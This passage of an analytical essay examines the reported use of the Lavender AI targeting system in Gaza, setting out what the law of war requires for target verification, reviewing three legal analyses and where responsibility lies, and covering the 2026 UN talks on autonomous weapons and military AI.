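The general permission itself is a harder problem for the autonomy argument. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong when it let officers adopt the lists. If so, somebody knew roughly what would happen and chose it. RUSI concludes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". A former Israeli intelligence officer, by contrast, says in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* that sitting in an office and setting the limits within which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths is "the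 ultimate abdication of responsibility".

Both are partly right. Someone who sets the limits has control, because he can tighten them, loosen them or switch the system off, but he is controlling a policy, not deciding about each person. A judge who ordered prison for everyone who failed a lie-detector test would be fully responsible for the results, but he would not have tried each defendant. Similarly, the official who accepted Lavender's lists had the authority to decide and knew the approximate error rate, but he knew nothing about most of the men on them.

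Humans who accept a machine's output can therefore control how many people an army attacks and how many mistakes it tolerates without controlling the decision to kill a particular man. The first kind of control is enough to make them blameworthy, but it does not protect someone the software has listed by mistake, which is the purpose of individual review.

Even controlling the policy requires the person in charge to keep learning what it does. Abraham's sources say officers lowered the cut-off and stopped checking whom the strikes had killed. If so, whoever accepted an error rate of 10 percent could no longer know whether it still held.

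Human control over the scale of the bombing seems to have lasted longer. According to Abraham's sources, the army had stopped bombing large numbers of junior operatives in their homes by April 2024, although Lavender could presumably have kept rating people.

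## What the law and the treaty talks say about nominal approval

The law of war has no separate test for autonomous targeting. Its main rules apply to the people who plan and order attacks. An army that uses Lavender to list targets has the same duty to verify them as one that lists them by hand. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this duty, set out in Additional Protocol I, probably also exists in customary law, both for wars between states and for wars against armed groups, so it would bind Israel too.

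The duty extends only to what is feasible, which is open to some argument. A 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An army under rocket fire may therefore check less than it would in a quiet month. But an officer who has seven hours between an alert and a bombing can't plausibly say he had only 20 seconds to check the target.

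The rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt is also imprecise, since it sets no percentage. If an officer knows only that one name in ten is wrong, he has the same 10 percent doubt about every man on the list. Some doubt also remains about targets people find by hand, so the figure alone does not make an attack unlawful. But the duty to verify requires officers to reduce the doubt where they can, and Abraham's sources say officers did not have to try.

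### Which reported practices would be unlawful

The same rules lead to different results for the officers' account and the IDF's.

| Reported practice | If the officers are right | If the IDF is right |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks people by likely membership of an armed group | Lawful in itself | The IDF says Lavender only organises existing information, which is lawful |
| An officer checks only that a listed person is male | Unlawful, unless someone else verified his identity before the attack | Analysts must have other evidence, which is lawful if they really examine it |
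| The list includes police officers and civil defence workers | Unlawful to attack them, unless they belonged to the armed wing or took part in the fighting | Analysts apply the usual legal test to each person |
| The air force bombs a junior militant at home | Lawful only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive and planners took feasible precautions | The same |
| The army sets a number of acceptable civilian deaths in advance | Unlawful if the number replaced a judgement about each strike | The number decides who must approve the strike, which is lawful |
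| The air force bombs a house hours after the last check | Unlawful if officers could feasibly have checked again | Staff look at new intelligence just before the attack |
| The army stops checking whom it has killed | Probably not unlawful in itself, but later strikes become harder to justify | The IDF assesses the results of its strikes |

Most of the disagreement is about facts, since the IDF does not claim that checking a target's sex would be enough.

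The fourth row is the main exception, because the two sides could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the harm was excessive. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, says striking people at home without confirming how many civilians are there seems to overlook the rule on precautions. That criticism would apply even if every man on the list were a militant.

In its *Questions and Answers* (2024), Human Rights Watch concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza risk leading Israeli forces to violate the rules on distinction and precautions. A claim about risk is easier to support than a claim that a particular strike was illegal, because proving illegality would require the file on that strike.

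### Three legal analyses

In a journal article, Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, asks how far commanders may rely on software recommendations. She concludes that commanders need to understand such systems better and take enough time to verify the targets the systems generate. She also writes that facial recognition can make identification more accurate and help armies obey the law, depending on the conditions in which they use it.

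Her later summary of this work, the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, is much blunter. She writes that a 20-second check of whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers used it only occasionally. She argues that software trained on the broad definition of a Hamas operative that the officers described will repeat that definition's mistakes. Facial recognition would not fix this, because it can identify a man but cannot establish whether he is a civilian, or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

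She also worries that a misleadingly high score displayed by these systems can become an anchor, leading a commander to judge everything else he learns against it. The officers said that no mechanism existed to detect mistakes. She draws her strongest legal conclusion from this, that continuing to use a flawed system without safeguards is unlawful if civilian deaths are foreseeable.

Andersin accepts that the reports are limited and hard to verify, and she makes her main conclusions conditional on their accuracy. Her statement about the 20-second check still seems slightly too strong, because an attack can be lawful even if one officer's check is very brief, provided that somebody else properly verifies the target. If nobody else did, as the officers' account suggests for many junior operatives, she is right.

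Renato Wolf, who works at two Australian universities, argues that most discussion has focused on how much time operators have and how biased they are, but that armies can also take precautions before an operator sees a name. He uses Lavender and Where's Daddy? as illustrations and says he does not assume that the IDF used them as reported.

He divides verification into stages, at each of which an army can reduce the risk of attacking a civilian by mistake. They fit the officers' account like this:

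1. *Legal qualification.* The army decides which people it may lawfully attack. It can do this for one named man or for a whole class, such as all operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. *Choosing a method of classification.* It decides whether soldiers will sort people on meeting them, analysts will sort them using files, or software will do part of the work.
3. *Choosing the features.* It decides which characteristics, such as patterns of phone calls, count as signs of membership.
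4. *Classification.* Lavender rates people, and everyone above the cut-off goes on the list.
5. *Identification and location.* Where's Daddy? reports that a listed man seems to be at home.

Wolf concludes that the duty to verify applies at every stage. He considers human oversight essential, but adds that the law sometimes also requires precautions that do not involve the operator.

In the invented town used earlier to explain Lavender's method, the software with the lower cut-off flagged 36 hidden members of the armed group and 200 civilians. A reviewer who caught half of the mistakes would leave 100 civilians on the list. With the stricter cut-off and no reviewer, the list would contain 16 civilians, although the army would miss 12 of the 36 members. Changing the cut-off takes a moment, whereas reviewing 236 people properly could take weeks, so lack of time would be a much weaker excuse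 for keeping the lower cut-off than for skipping review.

Israel and some of its defenders argue that lawyers should judge the whole targeting process, not only the use of the software. The whole process also matters under Wolf's approach, but this doesn't always help the IDF. Examining more of the process may reveal a careful review by a commander, but it may also reveal that the army chose poor training data and lowered the cut-off on days when it was short of targets.

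**Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak** reach the harshest conclusion, arguing that the use of Lavender systematically violated the law of war. Woodcock is an international lawyer who defended her doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam in March 2026, and Rehak is a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They published the paper *Automating civilian harm* in June 2026 and explained it that September in the interview *Automatisierte Todeslisten*.

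Woodcock argues, much as Andersin does, that the speed and number of the nominations, together with automation bias, leave people less opportunity to verify a target. She says officers clearly did not meet their legal duty, given the time they reportedly spent on each name. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she gives the example of software that was very good at telling dogs from wolves in photographs but turned out to be detecting only whether there was snow in the background. An officer who sees a rating of 90 likewise cannot tell whether it rests on something irrelevant unless he examines other evidence about the man.

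Rehak adds that the statistical method allows no serious distinction between civilians and lawful targets, because it is unclear how the software calculates the score or how officers choose the cut-off. He also says the army lowered the cut-off when aircraft were available and targets had run out. In his view, this shows the targets never had a real basis that could justify the strikes.

This last step does not quite follow. An army could start with the people it has the best evidence against, move down the list, and still have enough evidence for every strike. The practice becomes unlawful when the cut-off falls so low that the evidence about each man is inadequate. A moving cut-off does not prove that this happened, but the officers' account makes it quite likely, since B. said the broader lists included civil defence workers.

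Woodcock and Rehak also rely more heavily on the reports than the other two scholars. They consider the reports credible because the sources had practical experience, the systems described are technically plausible, and the accounts explain the destruction visible in Gaza. Technical plausibility shows that the IDF could have built such a system, but it doesn't show how officers used it. The destruction has other possible explanations, including the orders about civilian deaths and the demolitions by ground troops.

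One of their figures is particularly weak evidence. Woodcock cites a figure from the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets detected in real time in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. She says this suggests that the IDF targeted up to half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. But a system may detect the same vehicle many times, and detecting something doesn't mean deciding to attack it.

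Rehak (2026), in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, goes further and calls civilian harm the actual goal of such systems. If that were true, it would be a much more serious violation than careless verification, because Israel would have intended to harm civilians. Proving it would require evidence of what the people in charge wanted, because a high error rate is also compatible with commanders who wanted to kill militants and cared too little about anyone else.

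According to all three analyses, a human's presence does not make an attack lawful. Wolf's is probably the most useful for judging a real case, because he identifies decisions that investigators could examine one by one. He also relies on fewer assumptions about what happened in Gaza, so he does not say whether Israel broke the law there.

### Who would be responsible

If the army failed to verify its targets, Israel would be responsible as a state, whichever soldier or official made the mistake. Proving that an individual committed a crime is harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, but does not list a failure to take precautions as a separate crime. An officer who honestly believed that a man was a militant may therefore have contributed to an unlawful attack without being guilty of a war crime.

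The **analyst** is best placed to notice a mistake because he can look at the intelligence behind a name. If he ignored an IDF rule requiring him to look, much of the blame is his. If his superiors told him he didn't need to, more of it belongs to them, although an order does not excuse a soldier for a plainly unlawful act.

The officer who approves the name may know that some of his approvals are wrong without knowing which. If B. approved 50 names a day and 10 percent were mistakes, he approved about five civilians a day as targets. A prosecutor could argue that B. knowingly accepted their deaths. B.'s lawyer could answer that every army expects some mistakes and that B. never intended to attack a civilian. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if B. had time to check the names and chose not to.

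A commander may rely on what his staff tell him, within reason, because he can't investigate every target himself. Andersin calls for commanders to understand the software, and one who knows that Lavender produces scores can ask what other evidence exists about a man. But he may not know to ask if the report doesn't mention that the finding came from software, an omission two former senior officials described to The Washington Post. The people who designed the reports would then share responsibility for his ignorance.

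The **people who set the policy** made the decisions in Wolf's first three stages. They decided who counted as an operative and what role Lavender would have. Somebody also accepted the error rate of about 10 percent found in the sample check. Andersin's rule about continuing to use a flawed system applies most directly to these people, because they could have stopped using Lavender or added safeguards.

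Military commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But normally a subordinate must have committed a crime. If every officer believed that his targets were militants, prosecutors might have trouble finding such a crime, even if the procedure as a whole was certain to kill civilians by mistake. This serious gap in the criminal law exists whether a machine or a clerk draws up the target list.

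This Is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War* describes responsibility as spread between the operator, the developers and the command structure. Many people did contribute, but that does not make them equally to blame. A developer who warned of a 10 percent error rate is less to blame than an official who read the warning and dropped the checks. Human Rights Watch adds that technology companies have a responsibility under UN principles to respect human rights, and that secrecy about military contracts makes it harder for victims to obtain a remedy.

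### The draft text on autonomous weapons

The expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met from 31 August to 4 September 2026, ahead of a Review Conference in Geneva that November.

The group's draft changes between sessions. The May 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without an operator intervening in those tasks. Another part of the draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. The definition resembles those of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense, and it has the same weakness when human approval is only nominal.

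An operator who approves targets after a glance probably does not exercise appropriate judgement and control. But that requirement applies only to weapons that meet the definition, and the operator's approval may take the weapon outside it.

The word "can" in the definition closes part of this gap, because it would cover an armed drone whose approval step the army could switch off. The definition would probably still exclude Lavender, along with any drone that could never fire without an operator pressing a button, however little the operator knew about the target.

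Negotiators could cover the drone by defining intervention more strictly, for example by saying that an operator intervenes only if he has the information, time and authority to reject the target. That definition would be harder to enforce than a rule about buttons, because inspectors would need to know how crews used the weapon.

The campaigners Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots press most clearly for a stricter standard. They want states to require meaningful human control, which nominal approval would not provide. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations before the November conference. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the seven wanted rules that could prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. Whether such rules covered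 nominal approval would depend on how negotiators defined control.

### The agreement of November 2026

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal status. The group may recommend a binding protocol, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open".

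About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Under the consensus rule, any of the convention's 128 member states could have blocked a stronger text. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

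The Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. Only about 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, so some of the 163 would presumably accept a weaker instrument or a slower process.

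Governments that resist a treaty have long argued in these talks that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel have also argued that more precise technology could help protect civilians. Activists suspect a simpler motive, and the Associated Press writes that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons.

The argument from existing law is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the duty to verify already forbids much of what they describe, and no new definition is needed. But that duty does not require an army to record how long its officers spent on each name, or to disclose such records. Outsiders still cannot establish whether the army met the duty in Gaza. New rules could make violations easier to prove, even if they forbade nothing that is lawful today.

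The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks could produce a stricter treaty because no single government could block it. But the governments that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not join, so the treaty might not bind the armies that use these weapons most.

### The separate talks on military AI

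Decision-support software such as Lavender falls under a UN process on military AI as a whole, which PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, notes is separate from the talks on autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolution 80/58, of 1 December 2025, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and other organisations could discuss the subject but did not negotiate a treaty.

Human Rights Watch used the occasion to propose an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, including generative AI. It also asked states to reveal at once what role AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had taken steps to ensure that:

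- systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable or inappropriate data, or on data gathered in violation of human rights or other international law;
- people have meaningful control over all systems used in military operations, and the speed and scale stay within what users can mentally handle;
- life-and-death decisions are never "de facto automated", and people always make them in a deliberate and informed way;
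- all systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their uses and effects.

The third condition addresses nominal approval more directly than the draft definition of autonomous weapons. It would cover both Lavender and a drone with an empty approval step, because it concerns how people make the decision, whichever machine fires. The second condition would not be enough by itself, because B.'s quick checks may well have stayed within what a person can mentally handle even though he knew almost nothing about the men he approved as targets.

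The moratorium is worded so that a government could claim to be unaffected because it uses AI as only one source among several. The IDF already says that no tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. Whether such a claim was true would depend on how officers treated the software's output, which is why the demand for openness matters so much.

Human Rights Watch also wants states to agree on good practice for testing these systems before using them. It argues that armies are buying AI faster than anyone can test it, and that withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard. The reported sample check of Lavender illustrates the problem because it took place about two weeks into the war, after officers had begun using its lists.

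Many governments have little interest in a moratorium, and those that value military AI for its speed are unlikely to accept a rule intended to slow them down. Human Rights Watch itself writes that many governments now treat adopting military AI as a strategic necessity. Britain tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and said it could cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. Senior American officials have credited AI with much of the speed and scale of the campaign against Iran.

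A moratorium could also harm civilians. If software helps an analyst discover that a militant's phone has a new owner, an army that stops using the software may bomb the wrong man. Andersin instead suggests limiting the role of such software, especially where civilians are present, and slowing down the decisions. Analysts could then keep using software to search their files. But civilians are present almost everywhere in Gaza, so even this narrower rule would have required a very different campaign.
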